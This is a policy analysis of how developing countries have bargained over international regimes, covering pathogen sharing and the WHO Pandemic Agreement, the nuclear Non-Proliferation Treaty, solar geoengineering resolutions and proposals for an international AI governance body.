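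The tactic's documented harm was a gap in surveillance that lasted most of a year. No pandemic followed, but if H5N1 had begun to spread easily between people in Indonesia, the missing samples could have delayed both the warning and the vaccine.

### What the influenza framework delivered

Governments took four more years to agree on the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which they adopted in May 2011. It puts access to vaccines on an equal footing with the sharing of viruses. Laboratories in WHO's network exchange samples under standard terms. A company outside the network that wants a sample must sign a binding contract with WHO. According to *Equity in the Pandemic Treaty*, vaccine makers typically promise either to donate at least 10% of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it or to reserve at least 10% for WHO at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay annual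 contributions.

WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that these contributions have reached $350 million and that the framework has supported 86 countries. *Equity and Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Response* reports that WHO has 17 supply agreements with vaccine makers, covering about 11% of expected global production. The doses are due as they are produced, so poor countries would not have to wait until rich ones had finished buying.

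No flu pandemic has yet tested whether companies would deliver, or whether their governments would let the doses leave the country. The framework's definition of biological materials also leaves out genetic sequence data, as *Navigating the policy landscape* explains, and this gap has grown with technology. A company that can work from a published sequence does not need a sample, so it does not have to sign the contract that comes with one. *Pathogen dematerialization and the ABS loophole* adds that WHO has bargained with companies less forcefully than developing countries had hoped.

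Some developing countries have also gained factories. A WHO programme helps manufacturers in these countries make flu vaccine, and by 2023 the 14 companies in it could supply 7% of the world's potential pandemic production, according to *Influenza Vaccine Technology Transfer*. Three of them had signed the framework's supply contracts by March 2026, so manufacturers in the South now owe doses too. The programme is older than the framework, so it cannot be credited to Indonesia's refusal.

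How much the refusal contributed to the framework is partly a matter of inference. Experts already knew that poor countries would get little vaccine in a pandemic. But Fidler concludes that Indonesia changed the politics by using its samples as leverage, and the 2007 resolution dealt directly with Indonesia's complaint. Without the refusal, it seems unlikely that governments would have negotiated contracts with vaccine makers at that time.

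### A fifth of the vaccines

The framework did not help during COVID-19, because it covers only influenza. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with about three in four in rich countries. Developing countries then wanted a similar exchange for every dangerous pathogen. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, but left the details of the exchange to an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing.

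The agreement's text, which "The World and Japan" Database (2025) reproduces, already fixes the main percentages.

| | Influenza framework (2011) | Pandemic Agreement (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Flu viruses that could cause a pandemic | Pathogens with pandemic potential, which the annex is to define |
| Share of production for WHO | Usually at least 10%, either donated or at affordable prices | A target of 20%, with at least 10% donated and the rest at affordable prices |
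| Genetic sequences | Outside the contracts for samples | Part of the system |
| Status in November 2026 | In operation | Not yet open for signature |

Suppose the world's factories make 1 billion vaccine doses a month during a pandemic, and companies with WHO contracts make 600 million of them. WHO would receive up to 120 million doses a month, at least 60 million of them free. That is 12% of world output, while low- and lower-middle-income countries have nearly half the world's people. These countries would still have to buy or make most of their vaccine, but would have a guaranteed supply from the start.

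The fixed share was one of developing countries' key requests, according to the *Governing Pandemics Snapshot* (2025). They got much less on technology, the last point in dispute. The agreement promotes technology transfer "as mutually agreed", and a footnote defines this as "willingly undertaken", so no company has to hand over its methods.

The 20% rule also applies only in a "pandemic emergency", the highest level of alarm under WHO's regulations. For lesser international emergencies, the agreement leaves the supply terms to the annex. An Ebola outbreak could kill thousands in Africa without triggering the 20% rule, so developing countries want guaranteed supplies in lesser emergencies too.

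### Where the annex stands

The agreement cannot open for signature until WHO's members adopt the annex, and it then needs 60 ratifications. Negotiators began work on the annex in July 2025 and missed their deadline of May 2026. WHO (2026) announced on 1 May that they needed more time, and the World Health Assembly gave them another year. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) lists May 2027 as the new target. The ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a text, although Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that the Brazilian co-chair saw significant progress. Further rounds will follow in January, February and March.

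The main dispute is over when a user's obligations begin. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly from the Africa Group and the Group for Equity, submitted draft contracts that would bind users as soon as they gained access. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026), a briefing for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, reports that the EU and other industrialized countries responded with fears that full obligations at the earliest stage of research would slow science, burden small companies and lead users to avoid the system. According to Hindustan Times' *WHO’s pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*, developed countries have resisted making users sign enforceable standard contracts, and some proposals would have let users remain anonymous.

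In July 2026, negotiators were considering two models. The Africa Group's "federated" model would leave samples and data in the hands of countries or regional centres. A manufacturer would have to accept the centre's terms and sign a contract with WHO before getting access. The EU's "hybrid" model would connect existing laboratories and databases under common rules, with several kinds of access. Both include a laboratory network that WHO coordinates, binding contracts, and an identifier that follows a sample and its sequence from one user to the next. The two sides still disagree on who controls the data.

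Southern countries' interests differ here too. The Group for Equity's 33 members include Brazil, China and India, which have large vaccine industries, and countries with none. *Understanding the expectations, positions and ambitions of LMICs during pandemic treaty negotiations* notes that Brazil and Namibia both have laws on sharing benefits, but that Brazil's public investment in health and medicines gives it a much stronger negotiating position. Countries with factories might also have to set aside some of their output.

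### Can a country still withhold a pathogen?

Developing countries have less leverage now than Indonesia had in 2007, because viruses cross borders and anyone can email their sequences. *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens* recounts that Brazil's laws on genetic resources made it hard for foreign researchers to obtain samples of the Zika virus in 2016, but that negotiations over access became pointless once the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American scientists could collect it. Chinese scientists published the COVID-19 sequence in January 2020, and vaccine makers started work within days.

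Pakistan's delegate, speaking for WHO's Eastern Mediterranean region, answered this argument in November 2026 by saying that "availability somewhere is not the same as timely, lawful, transparent, and traceable access" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*). Companies may well obtain a virus sample eventually, but in a pandemic a delay of weeks matters. A government that expects nothing in return has less reason to report quickly. South Africa told the world about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and many countries responded by banning flights from southern Africa.

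The leverage is therefore mostly over speed, and using it harms both sides. While the annex remains unfinished, manufacturers lack agreed rules and developing countries have no guaranteed share of vaccines against diseases other than flu. Indonesia, speaking for the Group for Equity, told the November meeting that no country wanted to depend on charity in the next pandemic, but that is roughly Indonesia's position for now. Even so, *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), a Third World Network account, reports that some delegations in September saw no reason to rush.

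The South is not solely to blame for the well-documented delay, since North and South have each rejected the other's terms. The dispute has also improved the agreement for poor countries, because the percentages are now in its text. Whether poor countries receive the vaccine those percentages promise depends partly on the United States, which took no part in the final talks and left WHO in January 2026. An American company could still sign a contract with WHO, but the US government would have no duty under the agreement to allow the doses to be exported.

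### The nuclear bargain

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is based on a bargain that developing countries helped to write. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their nuclear weapons, and all other members promised never to acquire any. In return, Article IV recognized every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and required members able to share it to do so. Article VI committed all members to pursue negotiations on disarmament in good faith.

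The two superpowers' identical drafts of August 1967 contained no article on disarmament. Mexico proposed one the following month, together with a firmer duty to share technology, and versions of both went into the treaty. The final disarmament article was weaker than Mexico wanted, with no deadline or list of steps. Here the South's demands improved the text, but not enough to make it enforceable.

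Non-nuclear states could threaten not to sign the treaty, but for most developing countries this threat was weak because they had no prospect of building a bomb. India did have that prospect. It refused to join the treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and in 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. India was also worried about China, its nuclear-armed neighbour, so nobody can say whether a fairer treaty would have persuaded it to join.

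India's nuclear test led supplier countries to form what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts exports of sensitive equipment. Many developing countries objected that the exporters were narrowing the right they had received under Article IV. The suppliers had a serious reason for the restrictions, since India had just shown how a civilian reactor could serve a weapons programme. But in 2008, at American urging, the group exempted India from its main restriction. India gained access to nuclear trade without joining the treaty, while countries that had given up weapons remained bound by it. This is probably the best evidence for the complaint that the bargain depends on a country's importance.

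### Inspections and technical help

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology. Members' assessed contributions to the regular budget fund the inspections, while technical cooperation relies mainly on a voluntary fund. The G77 has complained about this for decades and wants money for technical cooperation to be "sufficient, assured and predictable". This closely resembles the complaint about UNEP's finances, that the North pays reliably for the work that limits what others do and treats funding for the rest as a gift.

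In practice the gap is smaller than this suggests. Members set a yearly target for the fund, a little under €100 million in recent years, and usually pay more than 90% of it. The agency helps about 150 countries and territories, and much of this work has little to do with power stations. The agency has trained cancer specialists and set up radiotherapy centres, and in the 1990s it helped Zanzibar eliminate the tsetse fly, which spreads a deadly cattle disease, by releasing males sterilised with radiation.

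Nuclear power itself has spread much less. South Africa has the only working nuclear power station in Africa, although Egypt is building one. High costs and small electricity grids explain this better than any broken promise, because a reactor is a poor investment for a country that cannot use or pay for its output.

The disarmament promise is harder to defend. The world's stockpile fell from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 in the mid-2020s, but most of the cuts came from agreements between Washington and Moscow, and it is unclear how much Article VI contributed. All five recognized nuclear powers are modernizing their forces.

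Developing countries had one more chance to bargain with their consent in 1995, when the treaty's original 25-year term ended and its members had to decide how long to extend it. Indonesia and some others wanted fixed periods, which would have let them judge progress on disarmament before each renewal. South Africa, which had dismantled its own nuclear weapons a few years earlier, supported an indefinite extension and proposed a set of principles to go with it. The members made the treaty permanent in exchange for those principles, stronger reviews and a resolution on a Middle East free of nuclear weapons.

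Those promises proved weak. The test ban that members had wanted by 1996 opened for signature that year but has never entered into force, and the Middle East zone has not been created. Once the treaty was permanent, non-nuclear states could no longer threaten to let it lapse. Extending it for fixed periods would probably have kept more pressure on the nuclear powers, but would also have made every member less certain that its neighbours would stay disarmed. Many developing countries valued that certainty more than the leverage.

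In 2017, 122 states, most of them developing countries, voted for a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons outright. None of the nuclear-armed states has joined it. The vote showed how many governments were dissatisfied, but it gave them no bargaining power with the nuclear-armed states.

### Two failed resolutions on solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, most likely with fine particles that aircraft release in the upper atmosphere. Researchers have estimated the early cost at a few billion dollars a year, which a single large country could afford. The technique would not remove carbon dioxide, and it could change rainfall in ways that help some regions and harm others. If it stopped suddenly after decades of use, the warming it had suppressed would return within years.

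Governments have discussed two draft resolutions on geoengineering in the UN Environment Assembly, but neither came to a vote. In March 2019 Switzerland proposed that UNEP assess geoengineering technologies and how to govern them. Its co-sponsors included Mexico and several poor African countries, among them Burkina Faso, Mali, Niger and Senegal. The main opponents were the United States and Saudi Arabia, both large oil producers, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal.

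Switzerland tried again in February 2024, proposing an expert group. By then the African position had hardened, and in August 2023 Africa's environment ministers had called for a global mechanism for the non-use of solar geoengineering. Their governments, supported by Colombia, Mexico, Fiji and others, feared that an expert group would make the technology respectable and wanted the Assembly to move towards non-use instead. Countries could not reconcile the two aims, and Switzerland withdrew this text too.

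Frank Biermann, a long-time advocate of a WEO, helped launch a campaign in 2022 for a non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. He and his colleagues argued that the present international system could not control the technology fairly, because powerful states would decide when to start and how much to cool the planet. This is the old objection that countries have an unequal say, and it is stronger here than for most environmental problems because one country's decision would change temperatures worldwide.

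Others in the South argue instead that the countries most exposed to heat have the most to gain if the technology works, and that without their own research they would depend on what Northern scientists tell them. The Degrees Initiative, a British charity, has funded researchers in developing countries since 2018 for this reason. An expert group with a strict mandate and a Southern majority might have eased some of the fears on both sides, but the 2024 talks did not get that far.

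A country set on geoengineering would need little from developing countries. Aircraft could spread the particles effectively from the tropics or subtropics, but bases in the southern United States or northern Australia would work as well as bases in Africa. Mexico's experience shows how limited territorial control is. After Make Sunsets, an American start-up, released balloons containing sulphur dioxide over Baja California in 2022, Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would prohibit such experiments. The company launched its next balloons from Nevada.

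Southern governments' main power is to withhold legitimacy, which they have done before with some success. In 2010 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity asked governments not to allow geoengineering, apart from small studies, until there was adequate science and international control. The decision is not binding, and the United States does not belong to the treaty.

UNEP received no mandate for an expert group after the 2024 dispute. Both sides can claim that this reduced or increased the danger, but neither can yet show it. Private companies have meanwhile continued their work. Stardust, an American-Israeli start-up, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop particles and the means to release them. Governments that want to restrain such companies will have to do more than refuse to discuss solar geoengineering.

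### An emergency platform for global shocks

After COVID-19, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a more general arrangement called an "emergency platform", which he first outlined in 2021 and detailed in March 2023. If a severe enough shock affected several regions and sectors at once, the Secretary-General would have convened governments, UN agencies, development banks, companies and private groups to coordinate a response. His examples of such shocks included pandemics, disasters in space, and the failure of digital networks. The platform would not have been a permanent organization.

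He asked governments to give him standing authority to do this, so that a crisis would trigger the platform without another round of negotiations. This speed was the platform's main attraction, but it was also the main problem for many developing countries. In the consultations of 2023 and 2024, they asked who would decide whether a shock was large enough. They worried that the Secretary-General could bypass the General Assembly, where they have a majority, and give donors and companies a place in decisions about their territory. They also insisted on respect for sovereignty and feared that the platform would draw attention and money away from development.

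The platform would have had no money or troops of its own and could not have compelled a government to do anything, which partly answers the worry about power. COVID-19 had also shown that poor countries lose most when nobody coordinates the response. But agencies and donors might have based their spending on the platform's plans, and a country in crisis would have been badly placed to object.

Guterres needed broad agreement, which developing countries could withhold. The *Pact for the Future*, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2024, asked him to consider ways to strengthen the UN's response to complex global shocks, within his existing authority and in consultation with member states. It dropped the platform's name and the automatic trigger. Developing countries kept their say over future emergencies but, unlike Indonesia and its allies in the dispute over flu, obtained no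 new money or guaranteed supplies.

The text was clearly weaker than the proposal. It is less certain how much the South was responsible, because Russia also opposed giving the UN more authority. Russia proposed a last-minute amendment on non-interference in countries' domestic affairs. The Republic of Congo, on behalf of the African countries, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7. Most developing countries wanted limits on the Secretary-General, but they did not want Russia to reopen a pact that also contained promises on development finance and on African seats in the Security Council.

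## Developing countries and proposals for an international AI body

In the Global Digital Compact, adopted with the Pact for the Future, governments promised a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on artificial intelligence (AI), neither of which can make binding rules. Some governments and researchers want a stronger institution. Developing countries have raised many of the same objections to such proposals as they did to a WEO.

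### What the UN has set up

In September 2024 Guterres's advisory body on AI examined seven prominent AI governance initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD's AI principles and the declaration of Britain's 2023 summit on AI safety. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States took part in all seven, while 118 countries, mostly in the South, took part in none. Most of the initiatives produced only declarations, so a country that missed one lost little. But the count may understate the exclusion, because it does not distinguish between governments that drafted a text and those that only signed it.

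The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. The panel's 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The panel's chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines.

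Representatives from 170 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026 (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*). Before the meeting, the organizers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The ranking combines rich and poor governments, so it does not show how far North and South differed. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027.

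Guterres wants a fund for this capacity-building. In February 2026 he proposed a target of $3 billion for skills, data and affordable computing power, and said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (News' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026)). Split equally, it would give each of the G77's 134 members about $22 million. In July the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, said that members would consider the fund in the session starting in September, and that it was too early to discuss figures. The Democratic Republic of the Congo supported the proposal that month.

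### Organizations and talks outside the UN's own bodies

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The founders include Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia. Arab48's *بقيادة صينية* (2026) also lists Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, and counts ten African states.

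Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented the organization as China's answer to the call of the Global South. He also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). The organization's published aims are general, such as keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair". It therefore appeals to governments that want training and recognition, and it has given no sign yet that it would restrain its host country's companies.

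Finland and Norway started a different initiative on 21 September 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), 22 leaders asked companies to accept mandatory pre-release testing of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems reach certain capability levels. Norway's prime minister compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, according to *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026).

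Five of the signatories represent G77 members: Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The text promises to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access to AI's benefits, but it does not mention a fund. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories. Without the United States and China, an international institution would have few frontier models to inspect.

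The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) reported in September that the new dialogue would meet by November. Shortly before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen that month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides would use the trip to advance the dialogue. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, both sides wanted to share good practice in testing models, keep human judgement in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents.

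On 20 November, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed always to involve humans in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included the agreement. The two governments can therefore still disagree about what they promised.

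### What developing countries have asked for

At their Havana summit in September 2023, the leaders of the G77 and China rejected "technological monopolies" that hold back developing countries. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building by consensus, with more than 140 sponsors. These texts show broad agreement on access and training, but they do not specify how strong an international AI body should be.

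Developing countries are divided on proposals for an international AI body. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) collects speeches from September 2026. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that AI "must be governed by rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Nigeria's vice president read out a statement from his president: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Argentina opposed regulating AI in advance and promised limited liability for companies that operate AI agents. India defended each nation's right to develop its own models.

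Pakistan took seriously the calls to slow frontier AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". It had joined China's organization two months earlier, and its foreign ministry's reasons included wider access to technology and help for developing countries (Dunya News, *Pakistan backs inclusive AI Governance as Ishaq Dar attends WAIC 2026*, 2026). Kenya and South Africa, by contrast, signed the Nordic call. Kazakhstan, which does not belong to the G77, signed both.

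As with UNEP's upgrade, the United States is a major obstacle whatever the South decides. Its delegate told the Security Council in September that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In Shenzhen, Trump again opposed any "globalist regulation".

### The argument over centralization

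In 2020, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp used the history of environmental, trade and security institutions to examine whether governments should centralize AI governance. They found that centralization could offer several of the advantages that supporters claimed for a World Environment Organization (WEO), such as more political weight, better coordination and fewer separate meetings for poorer governments.

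They also found that a central organization takes a long time to create and is hard to reform. This matters more for AI than for most environmental problems, because the technology may change while governments are still ratifying the treaty. The organization also has to choose between strict rules, which deter countries from joining, and mild rules, which attract members but achieve little. They concluded that a well-designed central body could do good, but a badly designed one could be worse than fragmentation.

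Governments have since split international discussion of AI among several forums. In 2027 a small country that wants to follow the subject can attend the UN Dialogue in New York on 3–4 May and an AI summit in Geneva on 21–22 June. Japan also wants to host a summit, and Britain plans to use its presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek common AI principles. The argument that a central body would make participation easier is therefore stronger now than in 2020. The argument that such a body would be slow has not weakened, so the case for creating one depends heavily on its powers and membership.

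No organization has yet had strong powers over AI, so the reactions described below are predictions based on existing measures and on what governments have said.

### Import bans and certificates

Robert Trager, a political scientist, and his co-authors published a plan in 2023 for an International AI Organization with real enforcement. It would work in four steps:

1. Governments agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
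2. The organization checks whether each country's authorities enforce them, and certifies those that do.
3. Certified countries ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries.
4. They may also refuse to sell uncertified countries the inputs for AI, such as specialized chips.

The organization would certify countries and leave each government to regulate its own companies, much as international bodies for aviation and shipping do. A government would have a strong incentive to join, because its exporters would suffer if it stayed out. The trade ban in the ozone treaty creates a similar incentive.

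For developing countries, the plan comes close to the worst version of the old fear. A clothing manufacturer in an uncertified country that uses a locally developed AI model to cut fabric could lose its foreign customers, even if the model is harmless. It could keep them by switching to a model from a certified country, probably an American or Chinese one. The ban would then discourage poor countries from developing their own AI more than it would punish them for using AI, and India wants to protect that development.

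Certification would also need trained officials and a lot of paperwork, a burden small exporters already face under the EU's carbon charge. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the models for Trager's plan, gives some idea of the consequences. Its roughly 40 members write rules against money laundering and list countries that apply them poorly. Most of the listed countries are relatively poor and are not members. A 2021 IMF working paper estimated that being listed reduces a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP.

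The list does prompt reform. South Africa, itself a member of the task force, went on it in February 2023, reformed its supervision of banks and companies, and came off in October 2025. So certification could improve regulation in the South, but a country might be penalized for its weak institutions for years before it had the means to improve them. An AI organization that paid for training and gave poor countries later deadlines would provoke much less resistance.

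Even without a trade ban, donors would probably make aid conditional on meeting an AI body's standards, as they might with the standards of a World Environment Organization (WEO). A development bank that pays for hospital software, for example, could reasonably require the borrower to use certified AI, because a failure could harm patients or expose private data.

### Chip controls as the new technology dispute

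Training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialized chips. American companies design most of them, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced ones. In the environmental disputes, developing countries complained that private owners asked too much for their patents. With chips, the seller is usually willing, but its government forbids or limits the sale.

The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide rule that gave 18 allies almost unrestricted access, capped sales to most other countries and kept the ban on China and other adversaries. The capped countries included Brazil, India and Kenya but also Poland and Switzerland, so the rule did not divide the world neatly into North and South. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, just before companies had to comply.

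In November 2026 the United States tightened its export controls again to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in other countries' data centres. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC but Face New AI Chip*, published by the news aggregator Head Topics, reports that exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence, and that companies based in the United States are exempt. If that description is right, an American company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence that a Malaysian competitor needs. The United States aims to contain China, but the controls also burden countries that are not party to the dispute.

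Responding in the Security Council on 24 November, Pakistan's ambassador said that measures taken in the name of technological security must not block other countries' access to technology and infrastructure, according to the Turkish report *Pakistan BM Daimi Temsilcisi Shah, nükleer komutada yapay zeka kullanımına karşı çıktı*. He did accept some limits, insisting that humans keep control of nuclear weapons (News, *Nuclear weapons must remain under human control*, 2026). A government can support safety rules and still reject a system in which one exporter decides who may buy.

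An AI organization that helped to enforce the present controls would very probably provoke the strongest form of the technology objection. One that guaranteed chips to countries that accept inspections might win considerable support, because access would depend on a known condition rather than a decision in Washington. This arrangement would resemble the nuclear bargain, and could fail in the same way if suppliers later tightened the terms among themselves. The United States would also have to agree to give up some control. China could supply chips instead, but relying on them would create a similar dependence.

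### Safety without development

AI safety, in the narrow sense, means preventing accidents, misuse and the loss of human control, but many Southern governments worry more about missing AI's benefits. The International Telecommunication Union counts 2.2 billion people without internet access (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). The IMF estimated in July that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over ten years in the right circumstances (The Straits Times, *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future*, 2026).

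The names of the AI summits have changed in the same direction as those of the environmental conferences. Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" in 2023, France an "AI Action Summit" in 2025 and India an "AI Impact Summit" in February 2026. Guterres called India's summit the first major one on AI anchored in the Global South (The Tribune's *AI future can’t be dictated by a few countries or billionaires* (2026)). India still worried in September that the South's concerns might "get deprioritised", according to Outlook India's *‘Need Greater Inclusion’*.

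An organization that tested only the largest new models would do little economic harm to most developing countries. Their hospitals and schools could keep using existing models, and the duties would fall on a few rich companies. The economic objection is therefore weaker than it was against environmental rules, which restricted industries in the South.

Developing countries' objection to an international AI body becomes much stronger if its safety rules cover open models, which developers publish so that anyone can run and adapt them. Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai, argued in Geneva that open models let developing countries adapt the technology to local needs. Chinese state media reported his remarks in *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026). A ban on publishing powerful models would take away a cheap source of technology. Yet once a dangerous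 model is public, nobody can recall it, and countries with weak computer security would be among the easiest targets. A fair body that restricted open models would have to offer poor countries affordable access to tested models.

According to the same account, Song thinks developing countries lack the capacity to assess AI, audit its security and help set standards. Funding training in these skills would serve both safety and development, since a regulator that can test a hospital's AI system for errors can also report a dangerous failure to an international body. The two goals conflict less over training than over access to models.

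### Where it would sit

China negotiates alongside the South, and its organization will have its headquarters in Shanghai. The UN's Dialogue alternates between Geneva and New York. The Nordic call does not specify a location for its proposed institution.

Basing an international AI body in London, Brussels or San Francisco would revive developing countries' complaint of 1972 that international institutions were concentrated in the North, especially if it replaced a body already in the South. The IAEA's inspectors travel from Vienna to sites all over the world, and testing software requires even less physical presence, which weakens the argument sponsors might make that inspectors should live near the companies they inspect. Nairobi is an obvious candidate, since the UN is expanding its offices there and Kenya's president signed the Nordic call.

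Basing the body in a developing country can fail to help small countries. If it were in Shanghai, for example, their embassies in China, if they have any, would be in Beijing, so Geneva would be more convenient for many of them. A travel fund and remote participation would probably help small delegations more than either location, though they would not satisfy the wish for recognition.

### A club of AI powers

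The case for a club of AI powers resembles Kennan's case for a club of industrial nations. The club's rules could take very different forms. For example, the United States and China could agree to test their own companies' models and warn each other about accidents. Other countries would gain from this, and few would have reason to object.

Developing countries would object if the United States and China decided who else could buy chips, train large models or publish them. Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Security Council that developing countries must not be "mere recipients of standards and norms" shaped by others. The US–China dialogue has so far dealt with incidents, testing and human control, so it does not yet raise this objection. The danger for developing countries is that if the two powers formed a working club, they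 could easily extend its rules to everyone else.

Universal membership does not guarantee developing countries influence either. In July an interviewer asked Baerbock how the UN could give the Global South more than "a performative seat at the table". She replied that agreement among 193 members was "almost impossible". A body that lets every state speak but takes no action leaves decisions to the AI companies and their home governments.

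### What the South could withhold

Most developing countries have much less bargaining power over frontier AI than China and India had over ozone, because companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the leading models. If every developing country except China refused to join a safety agreement, the number of dangerous new models would hardly change.

The other large difference is that China, which negotiates with the G77, is an AI power. It shares the South's interest in access to chips, and many poorer countries would welcome its help, but it also has an interest in keeping its companies free from inspection. China could support a Southern demand, such as a fund, and then drop it in exchange for US concessions on trade or chips. Developing countries would be wise to agree on terms among themselves before relying on China's support.

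Against this weakness stand five things that developing countries control to some extent.

Developing countries have a majority in the UN General Assembly, which appointed the scientific panel on AI despite American opposition. They can use that majority to create bodies, request reports and deny UN approval to an exclusive group of countries, but not to make a company submit to tests.

AI companies want access to the markets of India, Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked the social network X for ignoring its orders, and X complied within six weeks. A large country can evidently force a foreign company to obey local law, but a small one might lose the service unless it acted with others through a body such as the African Union.

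Countries with cheap energy and land can attract data centres, and the Gulf states have used this advantage to obtain American chips. But most developing countries have little to gain by refusing to host a data centre, because they want the investment and the company can usually choose another country.

The Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their minerals in September. The Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, and when it restricted exports in 2025, the price more than doubled, but it obtained no AI technology. China did better that October with controls on rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. Within weeks, the United States suspended a new export rule in return for China pausing the controls. China had this leverage because it refines rare earths as well as mining them, whereas the Congo sends most of its cobalt to China for refining.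 South Africa's call for more local processing is partly a response to this weakness.

Enforcing a ban on running a dangerous open model would require the cooperation of every country with a suitable data centre, because people could run the model in any country that refused. This need for universal cooperation is the closest parallel to the ozone treaty. It will probably become more important as powerful models get cheaper to run, but it matters little as long as the greatest dangers come from new models inside a few companies.

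On present evidence, the South as a whole has less bargaining power over frontier AI than it had over ozone, though India, Brazil and the Gulf states can bargain individually. That makes a generous settlement less likely. It also means a club could ignore poor countries' objections for some years and later find it needed their help to control the technology once it had spread.

### Two designs against the six objections

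Much depends on how an international AI body is designed, as two hypothetical organizations illustrate. Both would inspect the largest AI training projects and could order a developer to stop any project that failed a safety test.

The club has ten members: the United States, China and eight others with important AI or chip industries. It is based in Geneva and pays for its own inspectors. Its members deny chips to countries that do not follow its rules and ban imports made with those countries' AI.

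The proposed AI agency would be open to all UN members and based in Nairobi. Adopting a rule would require a majority of developing countries and a majority of the other members. Rich members and China would pay into a fund of $1 billion a year. Countries that accept inspections would be allowed to buy chips, and poor countries would get ten more years before any trade penalty applied to them.

| Objection | Likely reaction to the club | Likely reaction to the agency |
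|---|---|---|
| Conditions on aid | Strong: lenders could copy rules that borrowers had no part in writing | Moderate: lenders could still copy the rules, but borrowers would have voted on them and could get help to comply |
| Trade barriers | Strong: outsiders lose markets at once | Moderate: penalties remain but come later |
| Money and technology | Strong: no fund, and members control the chips | Weak at first, stronger if donors fall behind with payments |
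| Safety apart from development | Moderate for tests of large models, strong if the club restricts open ones | Weak to moderate, depending on whether the fund pays for uses as well as regulators |
| Seat | Moderate: familiar and convenient, but in the North | Weak in Africa; distant island states may still struggle to attend |
| Unequal voice | Very strong | Weak for the South as a group, stronger among small states within it |

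These are predictions of how governments would react, and their actual choices would depend on what they got in return. The fund would give the G77's 134 members an average of about $7.5 million each per year. A regulator that employed 50 specialists at $50,000 each would spend $2.5 million on salaries and have $5 million left for computing and training. That budget would be enough to run a working office in a small country, but not to develop a frontier model.

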